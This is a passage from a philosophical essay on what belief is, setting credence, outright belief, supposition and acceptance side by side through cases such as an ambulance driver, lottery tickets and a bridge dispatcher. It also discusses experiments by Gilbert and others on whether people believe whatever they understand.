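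Weatherson still thinks that beliefs normally lapse in this way, though he no longer defines them by credences. In his example, Erwin refuses to bet the welfare of all humanity on the Battle of Agincourt having taken place in 1415. If Erwin still believed that it had, and wanted what was best for everyone, refusing would be incoherent, because his belief would imply that the bet was safe. But refusing is not incoherent. Weatherson infers that Erwin does not believe that the battle took place in 1415 while he is considering the bet, though he may believe it again a moment later.

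Wedgwood describes a similar bet differently. Someone offers him a bet in which he wins a dollar if Dublin is the capital of Ireland and is tortured to death if it is not. He thinks it natural to reply that he definitely believes Dublin is the capital but is not confident enough to accept the bet. His practical credence falls below 1 for this abnormal purpose but stays at 1 for normal purposes, so he keeps the belief.

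Ross and Schroeder also think that the belief survives, and argue that it would be odd otherwise. In one of their cases, Sarah has heard that the sandwich on the left of the fridge is peanut butter, the one in the middle is tuna and the one on the right is almond butter. She can recognise the tuna, but the other two look alike. She is eating alone, and she likes almond butter best and peanut butter least, so she takes the sandwich on the right. If her preference for almond butter over tuna gradually fades, it will eventually be too slight to justify even a tiny risk of getting peanut butter. If belief depended on what her credence made it rational to do, she would then stop believing that the almond butter was on the right, simply because her tastes had changed.

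They add that dropping and regaining beliefs would waste effort. It is simpler for the ambulance driver to keep the belief and set it aside until she has delivered her patient.

Weatherson replies that in ordinary people these changes are predictable, easy to reverse and not accompanied by any feeling of shock, so he counts them as part of how belief normally works. He admits that he is much less confident of this than of most of his other claims. He also allows for exceptions, such as a stubborn man he calls Stubbie, who takes the same things for granted whatever is at stake. Stubbie keeps his beliefs, although he shouldn't. So for Weatherson, belief depends on a person's interests mainly because of a rule of rationality, not because of the definition of belief.

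I think the ambulance driver is better described as keeping her belief. Suppose that while she is heading south, her brother calls to ask whether he can take his bread van over the north bridge, and she says, "Yes, it's open." She takes it for granted that the bridge is open when she answers him but not when she chooses her own route. On Weatherson's second condition, she does not believe that it is open, because adding "if the north bridge is open" would change her answer to one of the questions that interest her. But she has just sincerely told her brother that it is. Wedgwood can easily describe this case, since he allows that someone may base two simultaneous decisions on different practical credences. And Erwin is incoherent only if believing something commits him to using it in every decision, which Ross and Schroeder deny.

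Work on self-control also makes the second description plausible. Fogal reports that the philosopher Soter argues that beliefs resemble emotions. We cannot simply choose to stop being afraid, but we can stop fear from having its usual effects on what we do, and Soter thinks we can do the same with a belief. It is unclear, though, how often someone can set a belief aside and still have it. If the driver carried urgent patients every day and never relied on the bridge being open, it would be hard to say what her default was, or which of her purposes were the normal ones.

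Her practical credence can't be what prompts her to set the belief aside, since it gives no chance to the bridge being closed and so leaves no risk for her to notice. Wedgwood thinks that her theoretical credence has to guide the change. He proposes that a rational person chooses practical credences that minimise her expected penalty for error, and that this penalty depends on the situation. The error is the distance between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best practical credence for our driver is 0.95, the same as her theoretical one. If it is the cube, the best is about 0.81, which is more cautious. If it is the error raised to the power of 1.1, the best is extremely close to 1.

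However, the best practical credence in a single uncertain proposition is never exactly 1 if the penalty is the error raised to a power above 1. The proposal needs a penalty with a different shape to yield the full practical certainty in Wedgwood's definition. The error plus its square would work, because it makes a practical credence of 1 best whenever the theoretical credence is at least 0.75.

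John MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief: What is it Good for?*, objects that this sort of supervision defeats the purpose of belief. He compares it to a parent who lets a teenager drive but has to stay ready to take over, and so must be as attentive as if she were driving herself. If the ambulance driver has to keep track of her credences and how bad an error would be to know when not to rely on her belief, it is hard to see what effort the belief saves her.

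A simple rule might be enough to tell the driver when to check her assumptions. She could check them whenever she has a patient on board, without working out the expected loss at each junction. MacFarlane anticipates this and replies that how bad an outcome is can itself depend on probabilities, since a fall we have a 99 per cent chance of surviving is less bad than one we have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. So a simple rule will sometimes fail to prompt a check when one is needed. But people do fail to notice when the stakes have changed, and a default can save effort overall even if the method for overriding it is unreliable, though how much it saves is a question for psychology.

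### Lottery tickets and coin tosses

The driver relies on a proposition in which her credence is 0.95. Williamson's character Lottie holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and she avoids forming a belief about whether it will lose, even though her credence that it will is 0.9999. The ticket wins, but Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything. She believed that the chance of losing was 0.9999, which was true. If she had believed that the ticket would lose, she would have been wrong. So she did not believe it, and a very high credence is not the same as outright belief.

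The premise account explains the difference well. Suppose the prize is $5,000 and Lottie values each dollar equally. From the premise that her ticket will lose, she could infer that it is worthless and throw it away. From the premise that its chance of losing is 0.9999, she infers that it is worth 50 cents. If she believed of every ticket that it would lose, she could also infer that no ticket would win, which she knows to be false. For Wedgwood, part of the functional role of outright belief is a tendency to avoid such inconsistency and to accept what follows from one's beliefs taken together. High credences have no such role. In a lottery with ten tickets, for example, it is consistent to have a credence of 0.9 that each one will lose.

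Real ticket holders are less consistent than Lottie. Most of them plan their week's spending without allowing for a win, and so seem to treat "my ticket will lose" as true, yet they would not give the ticket away. Whether they believe that it will lose depends on whether we take their planning or their keeping the ticket to show their default, and the definitions do not settle that. Williamson would ask whether they treat the proposition as people treat things they know. On his view, Lottie may refuse to rely on it because it is clear to her that she does not know that her ticket will lose.

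Williamson argues that even a credence of exactly 1 need not be an outright belief. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance of getting only heads in the first *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, and for the whole infinite series it is 0, so her credence that tails will come up at least once is 1. But she avoids forming a belief about whether it will, so when the coin in fact lands heads every time, she, like Lottie, has made no mistake.

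A result with a probability of 0 can still occur. Every particular series of heads and tails has a probability of 0, and one of them is going to occur. If Indira ruled out everything with a probability of 0, she would rule out every possible result. She must therefore keep some possibilities open even though she gives them no weight.

A hypothetical case in which a coin is tossed infinitely many times matters for Wedgwood's definition. Indira bets as though tails were certain to come up, so it looks as if she has a stable practical credence of 1, but she does not believe that it will. Wedgwood could say that practical certainty means leaving a possibility out of consideration altogether, not just assigning it a probability of 0. That would bring him closer to Williamson, who takes outright belief to involve a disposition to use a proposition as a premise in practical reasoning. Williamson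 adds that this disposition comes in degrees, since most people become less willing to rely on a proposition as the stakes rise, and that how strong it must be for us to call someone a believer depends on the context.

These definitions may not fit everything that people ordinarily call belief. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that the everyday notion is much weaker. A guest asked on television who will win a football league can say "I think Tranmere will" when she merely considers Tranmere likelier to win than any other team, even though she would be foolish to plan on it. Weatherson replies that he is interested in the state that amounts to knowledge when all goes well, whatever it is called in English. Williamson thinks that the ordinary word "believe" can also express a stronger state. For example, a preacher who tells his congregation that they have got to believe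 that Jesus can save them is asking them to do more than think it likely.

### Reasons we can share

MacFarlane agrees that belief has to do with premises, but he denies that its main purpose is to help individuals decide what to do. In his example, Sam is 99 per cent sure that he would get across a narrow board without falling. He will cross it to reach his lunch if it lies over a shallow ditch, but not if it lies over a deep chasm. MacFarlane thinks that Sam's credences and the value he places on each outcome completely explain why he crosses in one case and not the other, and that calling one of those credences a belief adds nothing to the explanation.

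He proposes instead that our beliefs keep track of what we would accept as a reason, and that we need reasons mainly to coordinate with other people. Something in our minds may keep our own credences roughly in order, but nothing makes one person's match another's. But we can agree on a few facts and what they support. Members of a hiring committee who weigh the candidates differently can still agree to appoint someone because she is the most highly rated teacher. A dispatcher and three drivers can plan on the basis that the bridge is open, even if each has a different credence that it is.

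MacFarlane supports this with cases in which belief matters for something other than choosing the best action. In one, from Lara Buchak, you leave your phone in a room with two women and a man, and one of them steals it. According to statistics, men commit 98 per cent of phone thefts. You might bet heavily that the man took it, but it would be wrong to resent him on that basis. If you saw a bulge in his jacket and he refused to meet your eye, you might come to believe that he took it, and resent him, even if you were less confident than the statistics would have justified.

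The other case is based on an idea of David Owens. You have always heard that your ancestors held slaves, and you are ashamed of it. You might still refuse a bet that paid you $1 if they did and cost you $100 if they did not. So you believe they did, but your credence is not above 0.99. MacFarlane argues that resentment and shame both require something we take to be a reason for them, and that only something we believe can be such a reason.

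These cases are a problem for the view that outright belief exists only to simplify decisions. MacFarlane concludes from them that belief can sensibly be ascribed only to social reasoners, and not to a solitary AI, but the cases do not show that a believer must have other people to coordinate with. He also says there is no real basis for attributing beliefs to a dog, although he is willing to attribute credences to it. Williamson holds that animals without language can combine information from different sources and act on it, and that relying on information in this way is enough for belief.

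MacFarlane accepts that we also reason alone, but he thinks that when we do, we are preparing to justify ourselves to others. Reasoning may have arisen for that purpose, and that may still be its main use. But a driver stranded for good on an empty island could go on inferring that one path is dry because the rain has stopped, and she would be wrong if the rain had not stopped. She would still seem to have beliefs. The proposal explains what belief is especially useful for better than it explains what having a belief requires.

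### Premises on any subject

A piece of information can guide one activity without being available for anything else. Stephen Stich used this fact in 1978 to distinguish beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. His examples include the rules of grammar that many linguists think our minds store and use to recognise well-formed sentences. Suppose one of the rules stored in a woman's mind conflicts with Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, and she comes to believe that if this rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she believed the rule, she could easily infer that he is mistaken. The stored rule helps her judge sentences, but she cannot combine it with her new belief, so she draws no conclusion about Chomsky.

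Stich held that beliefs, unlike such states, are inferentially integrated. A person can combine any belief with any of her others, on any subject, to reach new ones. The driver can infer from the bridge being open that the repair crew has finished. If she also believes that her cousin works on the crew, she can conclude that he is free for lunch. Some other mechanism may store the exact curve of the approach road and help her steer round it. If she can't use that information to draw the curve, answer a question about it or warn another driver, by Stich's test she does not have a belief about the curve.

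The requirement explains why a proposition has to be more than an input to a single task, but human beliefs often fail to meet it. David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he presumably relied on different ones on different occasions and did not notice the conflict until he put them together. Similarly, Ben knew that his usual bridge was closed but failed to work out that his new route would take him past the dry cleaner's.

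Defenders of the premise account can treat some of these as lapses. Weatherson allows that someone may believe a proposition and fail to see that it bears on a question until we mention it, as long as this happens only occasionally. Wedgwood likewise requires only a disposition to be consistent and to draw the consequences of one's beliefs. But Lewis's mistake was not a momentary slip, and if Marley-Payne is right that a person believes a proposition only relative to a task, such divisions may be common.

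It seems better to treat integration as a matter of degree. Lewis could have combined his three beliefs at any time, and did once he considered them together, whereas the woman in Stich's example could not infer anything from the rule of grammar however long she reflected. The rule is not available to her general reasoning at all, and a few missed inferences like Lewis's are weak evidence that a proposition is unavailable in this way. We should be equally lenient when testing language models for the same ability, since a standard that required every connection would leave people with hardly any beliefs.

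## Entertaining, supposing and imagining

Someone can reason from a proposition without believing it, for example by supposing it for the sake of argument or playing a game in which it is true. An account that defines belief as readiness to use a proposition as a premise has to exclude these cases. It also has to distinguish believing a proposition from merely having it in mind.

### What belief adds to entertaining

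Entertaining a proposition already involves some readiness, which Price compares in the Gifford Lectures to being poised to run. He says that someone who understands a sentence about a mouse in the bathroom is ready to recognise such a situation if she meets one. She is also ready to work out what would follow if the sentence were true, such as that the mouse must have got in somehow. We seldom do this in practice, since we can follow a fast talker who utters twenty sentences in a minute, too fast for us to work out what would follow from each one.

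A driver who reads "north bridge open" on an undated leaflet is ready to infer that if the bridge is open, she can reach the first village by 9.20, even if she doesn't believe the leaflet. If she then hears on the radio that the bridge has reopened, and believes it, she is ready to conclude that she can reach the village by 9.20.

- She concludes that she will reach the village by 9.20.
- She plans a single route and loads the van to suit it, where before she had to allow for both.
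- When a colleague asks, she says that the bridge is open. Before, she would have said that she didn't know, or that a leaflet said so.
- She stops looking into the matter and doesn't phone the highways office.

The older theory of belief as a mental act gives a different account of what belief adds to entertaining. In *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)*, another of the Gifford Lectures, Price says that assent adds preference and confidence. Someone who assents has several alternatives in mind and favours one, so rejecting the others, with more or less confidence. But Price recognises that we often take things to be true without doing any of this. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson imagined a walker who sees a man from behind with a friend's build and clothing, and greets him with a familiarity that would be rude to a stranger. The man is a stranger, but that possibility had never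 occurred to the walker, so he did not prefer one alternative to another. Price thinks that the walker did not have any degree of confidence either, and simply had no doubts.

The functional account handles this case more easily. The walker acted on the proposition that the man was his friend, would have said so if asked, was not looking into it, and was shocked to find it false. He acquired his readiness to act on the proposition carelessly, but it was the same readiness that considered assent would have given him.

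### Supposing something in order to reject it

A person can also reason from a proposition to show that it is false. Here is a proof by contradiction that there is no largest whole number.

1. Suppose that there is a largest whole number, and call it *N*.
2. Adding 1 to a whole number always gives a whole number, so *N* + 1 is a whole number.
3. *N* + 1 is larger than *N*.
4. So *N* is not the largest whole number, which contradicts line 1.
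5. Therefore, there is no largest whole number.

The mathematician relies on her supposition from line 1 to line 4. At line 5 she discharges it, meaning she stops relying on it and draws a conclusion that does not depend on it. She can still assert that conclusion and the rule about adding 1, which she believed all along, but not her statements about *N*, because there is no such number. She reasoned properly from "there is a largest whole number" without ever having to believe it.

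The driver does something similar at nine o'clock when she thinks, "Suppose the north bridge were closed. I'd have to take the south bridge, which takes 45 minutes, so I'd arrive at 9.45." When she discharges the supposition, she keeps the conditional that if the north bridge is closed, she will arrive at 9.45. She can believe this while believing that the north bridge is open. She does not keep the conclusion that she will arrive at 9.45. If she phoned the customer to say so, she would have forgotten that she was only supposing the bridge was closed.

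She might also reason that if the north bridge were closed, vans would be queuing at the turning for the south bridge. She sees no queue, so she concludes that the north bridge is open. She has then used the proposition that it is closed to reach the belief that it isn't. In a footnote to the Gifford Lectures, Price quotes Ramsey's phrase for this kind of reasoning, "adding a proposition hypothetically" to one's stock of knowledge. If using a premise were enough for believing it, she would have believed both that the bridge was closed and that it was open within a few seconds.

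### Pretending and imagining

Suppositions in a proof usually lead only to other propositions, but pretence leads to action. Suppose the driver is at home playing with her daughter, who has laid a plank between two chairs and said that it is the north bridge and that it is open. The driver pushes a toy van across, works out that the baker on the far chair will now get his flour before his shop opens, and makes him cheer.

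We can explain the mother's action by her beliefs and desires, as we did with the actress playing a courier. She wants to play with her daughter and believes that pushing the van across the plank is part of the game. This explanation seems less natural for the daughter, who may be too absorbed to think about what the game requires. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) hold that assuming or supposing a proposition disposes a person to behave as if it were true, just as believing it does, and that imagining it may do so too. If they are right, this disposition cannot be what distinguishes belief from assuming or supposing.

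Imagination can also affect what people do when they are not playing. Halfway across the real bridge, the driver pictures it collapsing under her, grips the wheel and speeds up. She doesn't believe it is about to collapse, or she would not have driven onto it.

A defender of the functional account can exclude these cases by adding conditions. One is that the premise must be available by default. The driver relies on the bridge being open without deciding to, whereas the mathematician has decided to use her premise for the length of a proof. Another is that the premise must be available outside the exercise. If a customer phones during the game and asks whether the north bridge is open, the driver answers from what she heard on the radio and ignores what her daughter announced.

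We might also require that the person be ready to act on the proposition in earnest, with a real van and real parcels. Price's charge of circularity against the word "serious" applies to "in earnest" too, but the previous condition may already be enough. We can recognise a game or a proof by how it begins and ends, and by how the person keeps its conclusions apart from her other reasoning, without first finding out what she believes. Acting in earnest is then just acting outside such exercises.

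The frightened driver's image of the collapsing roadway affected little except her hands and her foot, even though she was not taking part in an exercise. She did not conclude that the cars behind her were in danger, or plan another way home. These conditions are harder to apply to the driver who accepts her dispatcher's assumption for a whole morning, because that assumption leads her to drive a real van north.

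Shah and Velleman distinguish belief mainly by how we come to have it and give it up. People adopt an assumption because it is useful in an inquiry or argument, and keep it while it remains useful, whether or not it is true. Beliefs tend to respond to evidence. If the driver sees a barrier across the north bridge, she will normally stop believing the bridge is open, but she can keep supposing it is for as long as she likes.

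Shah and Velleman think that responsiveness to evidence is only part of the difference between believing and supposing. When the driver asks herself whether to believe that the bridge is open, she ends up asking whether it is open, and nothing else seems relevant. This does not happen when she asks whether to suppose that it is open. Responsiveness to evidence cannot explain this contrast by itself, because wishful thinking sometimes influences what we believe. If beliefs had to respond to evidence alone, those formed by wishful thinking would not count as beliefs. If they only had to respond to evidence to some extent, the driver could reasonably let other considerations count when she asked herself what to believe. Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

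Responsiveness to evidence fits easily into a functional account, because it concerns what causes a belief. A standard of correctness is harder to describe in terms of causes and effects. A functionalist could reply that we use the standard to assess a state once we have classified it as a belief, and that what the state does can still make it a belief.

### Whether we believe whatever we understand

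Some philosophers have doubted our assumption that people can understand a proposition without believing it. Bain thought that people have a "primitive credulity", and Price finds a similar doctrine in Spinoza. On this view, as Price explains in the Gifford Lectures, the mind naturally accepts any proposition it considers unless something prevents this; we have to learn to suspend judgment, and we easily lose the ability when we are tired, frightened or angry. The essayist Walter Bagehot held that a child at first believes everything. Price thought the view clearly had some truth in it, but also that he sometimes understood a sentence without taking any attitude towards it.

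Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, suggest that this impression of neutrality may be an illusion. They tested a hypothesis they attribute to Spinoza, that we believe every proposition as we understand it and can reject it only afterwards. The alternative, which they attribute to Descartes, is that we first understand a proposition and then decide whether to believe it.

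They compare the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work but makes a new, unchecked novel look like non-fiction. The two systems give the same results if the librarian has time to finish. If someone interrupts her, the Spinozan librarian will mistake fiction for non-fiction, but not the reverse.

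In the first experiment, 35 students read statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so the students could not judge the statements themselves. After most of the statements, the computer displayed "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to say which statements were true and which were false.

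The interruption made little difference to students' accuracy on true statements, which was 55 per cent without it and 58 per cent with it. On false statements, accuracy fell from 55 to 35 per cent. Students called 33 per cent of the interrupted false statements true, compared with 21 per cent of the uninterrupted ones. This last difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.067), and each student saw only two interrupted false statements.

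Gilbert and colleagues argue against the possibility that the students forgot what the computer had said and tended to guess "true". When asked about statements they had never seen, the students called 8 per cent false and only 3 per cent true. They were also no slower to answer about interrupted statements, though they might have been if they were unsure.

In the second experiment, students watched videotapes of smiling men, each labelled as genuinely or falsely happy. Interruption reduced correct answers about false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent, while correct answers about genuine smiles went from 60 to 65 per cent. Showing the label before the face rather than after it made no difference, so being warned did not help. These figures mean that after an interruption the students called about 65 per cent of the smiles genuine, whichever label they had seen. We would also expect this result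 if they had forgotten the labels and tended to guess that a smiling man was happy. The experiment included no unseen faces to test for that tendency.

In the third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged whether sentences about it were true. They had speed-read some of these sentences about ten seconds earlier, with no instruction to judge them. Speed-reading raised correct judgments of true sentences from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent and lowered correct judgments of false ones from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent. This is the most direct test of the effect of merely understanding a sentence, and reading one did make students more likely to call it true. But they still rejected three-quarters of the false sentences they had speed-read, and some of the effect may be due to the sentences seeming familiar.

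Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone followed this in 1993 with an experiment in which participants played the role of judge. They read robbery reports that mixed true and false statements, distinguished by the colour of the print (Marsh and Yang, 2017). The false statements made the crime sound worse in some reports and less serious in others, and some participants had to watch for digits while they read. An essay on the website Read the Sequences reports that undistracted participants recommended sentences averaging 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they made it sound less serious. The gap was much wider among the distracted participants.

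### Later experiments

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing about what a twyrin is. The only way to remember this may be to remember the original statement and add that it is false. But learning that someone doesn't own a television tells you that he is unusual, and you can remember that instead.

Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students photographs of people with statements about them, labelled true or false, and sometimes interrupted with a tone that the students had to classify as high or low. Interruption impaired memory for falsity but not for truth when the statements were uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", as Gilbert had found. It had no such effect when the statements were informative if false. They add that the 1993 experiment's designers also deliberately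 chose statements that were uninformative when false.

Their other experiment bears more directly on whether we can entertain a proposition without believing it. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then decided as quickly as they could whether a string of letters was a word. People usually recognise a word faster when something they have just read has brought it to mind. The students recognised words such as "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average when they had been told that the statement was true, 721 when they had been told that it was false, and 698 when they did not yet know. So they did not treat an undecided statement as they treated a true one. A defender of the Spinozan hypothesis could say that the students believed an undecided statement briefly and stopped within the four seconds it was on the screen, but they did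 not yet have a reason to reject it.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, tested the Spinozan view with better controls for guessing. The share of correct answers depends on whether people remember the statement and its label, and on how they guess when they don't. On the Spinozan view, distraction should impair memory only for the label "false", because the mind adds no label to what it takes to be true. They found that distraction also impaired memory for "true". Fazio, in *How do we decide what's true or false?*, concludes that people label statements when it is useful to do so. In a trivia quiz, for example, it helps to know which answers are wrong as well as which are right, but there is little use in remembering a wrong translation.

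The evidence for the Spinozan model is also limited because most of it comes from made-up facts, as Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out in *You don't have to believe*. Someone who reads that glarks have brown fur can only check this against what the experimenters have told her, whereas the driver can check a claim about the north bridge against what she heard on the radio and whether there is traffic on the road.

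Together, these results make it unlikely that we believe everything we understand, though distracted people can end up believing a statement even after reading that it is false. If we did believe everything we understand, the functional account could still be right, because beliefs can be very brief, like the motorist's belief that there is water on the road. The driver might believe the leaflet for an instant and then stop believing it, and the mathematician would believe for an instant that there is a largest whole number. The definition of belief would be unchanged, but we would have many more beliefs than we thought, and entertaining a proposition would always begin with believing it.

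Most of the experiments measured memory for the labels "true" and "false", whereas a functional test measures what people would conclude and do. The prison sentence experiment comes closest to this, because participants had to use what they had read to choose a sentence. But a distracted participant could have forgotten that a statement was false and come to believe it only when choosing the prison sentence, not while reading.

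To find out whether the driver believes what the leaflet says, it would therefore be better to wait until she is busy with something else and see whether, without a reminder, she plans her route on the basis that the bridge is open or tells someone that it is. This would tell us more than a single question just after she has read the leaflet. A program that has the sentence in its memory would have to pass the same kind of test to count as believing it.

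## Why accepting a proposition may fall short of believing it

People usually keep the conclusions of a game or a proof apart from the rest of their lives, but a premise adopted for work can guide real decisions all day. Suppose a dispatcher sees traffic crossing the north bridge one morning and thinks the bridge is open. Her company requires dispatchers to treat it as closed until the highways office confirms in writing that it is open, and no confirmation has come. She sends every van over the south bridge, allows 45 minutes for the trip instead of 20, and warns a baker that his flour will be late. She doesn't believe that the north bridge is closed, but she reasons from that proposition and acts on her conclusions all morning.

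Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes a lawyer who believes on the evidence that her client is guilty. She accepts that he is innocent while she is trying the case, but not at brunch with her friends.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, defends a distinction between belief and this kind of acceptance. In one of his examples, a man planning a large building project has to decide whether he can afford to do it all at once. His contractors can only give him a range of likely costs, so he takes it for granted that each will charge the most they have mentioned. He would reason differently if he were offered a bet on the total, won by whoever guessed closer. Suppose three contractors each expect to charge between $10,000 and $14,000. He plans on spending $42,000 even though he might bet on a total of $36,000.

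If being ready to use a premise were enough for believing it, the builder would believe the work will cost $42,000 and the dispatcher would believe the bridge is closed.

### Cohen's definitions

L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), defines believing a proposition as being disposed to feel that it is true, and that its denial is false, when attending to the matter. He defines accepting a proposition as following a policy of relying on it as a premise in some setting, even if it does not feel true.

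Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, explains that the feeling is something like being struck by how things are, rather than working it out, and need not be a sensation or an emotion. He also thinks Cohen should not have mentioned truth, because a creature could have beliefs without the concept of truth. When the dispatcher considers the bridge, it strikes her as open, so on Cohen's definitions she believes it is open but accepts that it is closed.

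Cohen holds that acceptance is voluntary and belief is not. Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, observes that he could decide to raise his arm if you offered him a thousand dollars, but he cannot decide what to believe. Alston says that if he tried to make himself believe, right away, that Salem was the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't know what button to push". We also can't always get rid of a belief by rejecting it. Mosterín describes someone who grew up believing that 13 is unlucky and now rejects the idea as superstition, but still avoids hotel rooms with that number.

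We can't choose to accept just any proposition. In Alston's example, the captain of a defensive team in American football thinks the other side will probably send a runner into the middle of the line. He isn't sure, but he accepts that they will and positions his players accordingly. He could have declined to accept any prediction, but he could not have accepted that the quarterback would run the wrong way.

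Cohen also says that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty, whereas acceptance is all or nothing. He adds that someone who accepts some propositions also accepts whatever she recognises as following from them, which isn't true of belief. The dispatcher sees that if the bridge is closed, the half past eight van can't reach the baker by nine, so her policy also commits her to planning on the van missing that time.

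Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, shows why high confidence does not extend to consequences in this way. Suppose a person believes whatever she gives a credence above 0.9. If she has a credence of 0.94 in each of two unrelated propositions, her credence that both are true should be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. She then believes each of them but not both together. If she has 22 unrelated propositions, each with a credence only just above 0.9, her credence that at least one is false should also be just above 0.9. She will believe every one of them and also believe that they are not all true. Someone who has written a long, careful book may be in this position, known as the preface paradox, because she stands by each statement but expects from experience that there is a mistake somewhere.

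But an author cannot ignore a critic who shows that her claims together imply something she denies. Dellsén concludes that the claims we treat as given when we try to understand something must be consistent, and that treating them as given is a kind of acceptance.

Cohen's last two contrasts separate acceptance from confidence more clearly than from outright belief. Wedgwood describes outright belief as all or nothing too, and says it tends to extend to what follows from it. The disagreement may be partly about words. Cohen allows that animals and infants have beliefs but not acceptances, because he ties acceptance to language. MacFarlane draws nearly the same distinction when he allows a dog credences but not beliefs. Cohen has shown only that the dispatcher adopted her premise by choice and doesn't feel it to be true.

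### Accepting in one context and not in another

Bratman adds that what a person reasonably accepts can vary with the context, but what she reasonably believes does not. Soter points out that it would be odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. Acceptance often changes in this way. Mosterín imagines the engineer of a planned toll bridge, who assumes unrealistically heavy traffic so that the bridge will be strong enough. The finance manager assumes unrealistically light traffic so that the tolls will cover the costs. One person could do both jobs and rely on both figures without believing either.

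For the engineer, as for Bratman's builder, mistakes in one direction have worse consequences than mistakes in the other, but Bratman also describes other reasons for accepting a proposition. A man whose close friend has been accused of a terrible crime may take the friend's innocence for granted when deciding whom to invite to dinner, but should not do so if he is on the jury. A soldier writes home in the morning that he doubts he will survive the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield assuming he will be there to carry it out, because he could not plan it otherwise. Bratman denies that this is mere supposition or pretence.

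Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, replies that we can explain what all these people do by their beliefs and goals, without positing another attitude. The builder believes that the highest total is unlikely but possible and would ruin him, and he wants to avoid ruin. The friend may have the same beliefs about the crime at the dinner table and in court, but at dinner he cares about loyalty and in court about reaching a true verdict. The soldier wants to do his duty and thinks that giving in to despair would stop him.

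Paglieri's explanation works well for another of his cases, a person who is wary of everyone he passes in a rough part of a city. Any one of them might be a thief, so the person need not reason from the premise that they all are. But the explanation doesn't settle how the builder reasons. One builder might add up the highest estimates and compare the sum with his savings, while another considers how likely each total is and how much harm it would do. They may well make the same decision, as the two baseball fans did when they chose the same bet, but only the first uses "the work will cost $42,000" as a premise. The first builder's beliefs and goals explain why he adopted a premise he doesn't believe, but they don't show that he reasons without it.

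Robert Stalnaker uses the word "acceptance" differently, for a broad category that includes believing, presupposing, assuming and supposing. In a passage that Paglieri quotes, he defines accepting a proposition as treating it as true in one way or another, ignoring for the moment the possibility that it is false. Bratman's builder looks like a counterexample to the claim that belief is a kind of acceptance, because he believes that the work will cost about $36,000 but does not plan on it. Stalnaker could reply that the builder would rely on that figure in the bet, and that treating it as true in one way is enough.

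Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" for an attitude to scientific theories. On his view, to accept a theory is to believe that its claims about observable things are true and to commit oneself to using its concepts to deal with new phenomena. A physicist can therefore accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist. Mosterín thinks that even this requires too much belief, since scientists often accept a theory with known empirical difficulties for lack of a better one. Van Fraassen's distinction is little help with the dispatcher because, as Paglieri says of factual statements in general, it is hard to see how someone could accept one in this sense without believing it. Anyone can see whether a bridge is open, so the proposition that it is open is itself a claim about observable things, and accepting it would mean believing it.

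Keith Frankish uses the term "premising policy" for a commitment to use a proposition as a premise. Unlike Cohen, he thinks our conscious outright beliefs are premising policies. The lawyer's policy is not a belief because she suspends it whenever she wants to reason only from what is true. So Frankish agrees that accepting a proposition for some purposes falls short of believing it, but he thinks the difference lies in the scope of the policy rather than in a feeling.

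### Regulation for truth

Shah and Velleman use "acceptance" broadly, for any attitude of regarding something as true. Belief differs from other kinds of acceptance because it responds to evidence, which they call regulation for truth, and because it is correct only if true. This regulation need not be deliberate, as when the dispatcher looks out of the window and her eyesight regulates her belief.

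Their view may explain why we can't believe at will. A person can affirm anything in her own mind, and the affirmation may leave a lasting trace. But if she doesn't care whether it is true, she is telling herself a story or making a conjecture, and what remains is a fantasy or an assumption. To make a judgment, she has to be trying to get the answer right. The dispatcher could adopt her premise as soon as she read the rule because she wasn't trying to find out whether the bridge was closed.

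Wishful thinking is a hard test for this criterion. Suppose the driver badly wants to be home for her daughter's birthday tea. She hears a vague rumour that the repairs on the north bridge will finish early, and is soon sure that the bridge is open. She promises her daughter that she will be back by four and heads north. Her certainty comes mostly from her wish, but it still seems to be a belief, though a foolish one. Shah and Velleman therefore require only weak regulation, meaning that evidence has enough influence on her that she would change her mind if she saw the barrier down.

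The dispatcher's premise meets that requirement too, because she will drop it when the letter comes from the highways office. A court regulates its verdicts even more carefully. Mosterín describes judges and jurors who are convinced that a defendant is guilty but cannot accept his guilt, because the evidence that convinced them is inadmissible. He says the rules of evidence are rational if, in the long run, they clear most innocent people and convict most criminals. A verdict of not guilty may thus come from a system that is better at reaching the truth than the driver's hopes are, even when no juror believes the defendant is innocent.

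Shah and Velleman could use their standard of correctness to answer this. The driver was wrong if the bridge turns out to be shut, but the dispatcher made no mistake even if it turns out to be open, since she was only following the rule. The jury is harder to classify this way, because people say a jury got it wrong when a guilty man goes free.

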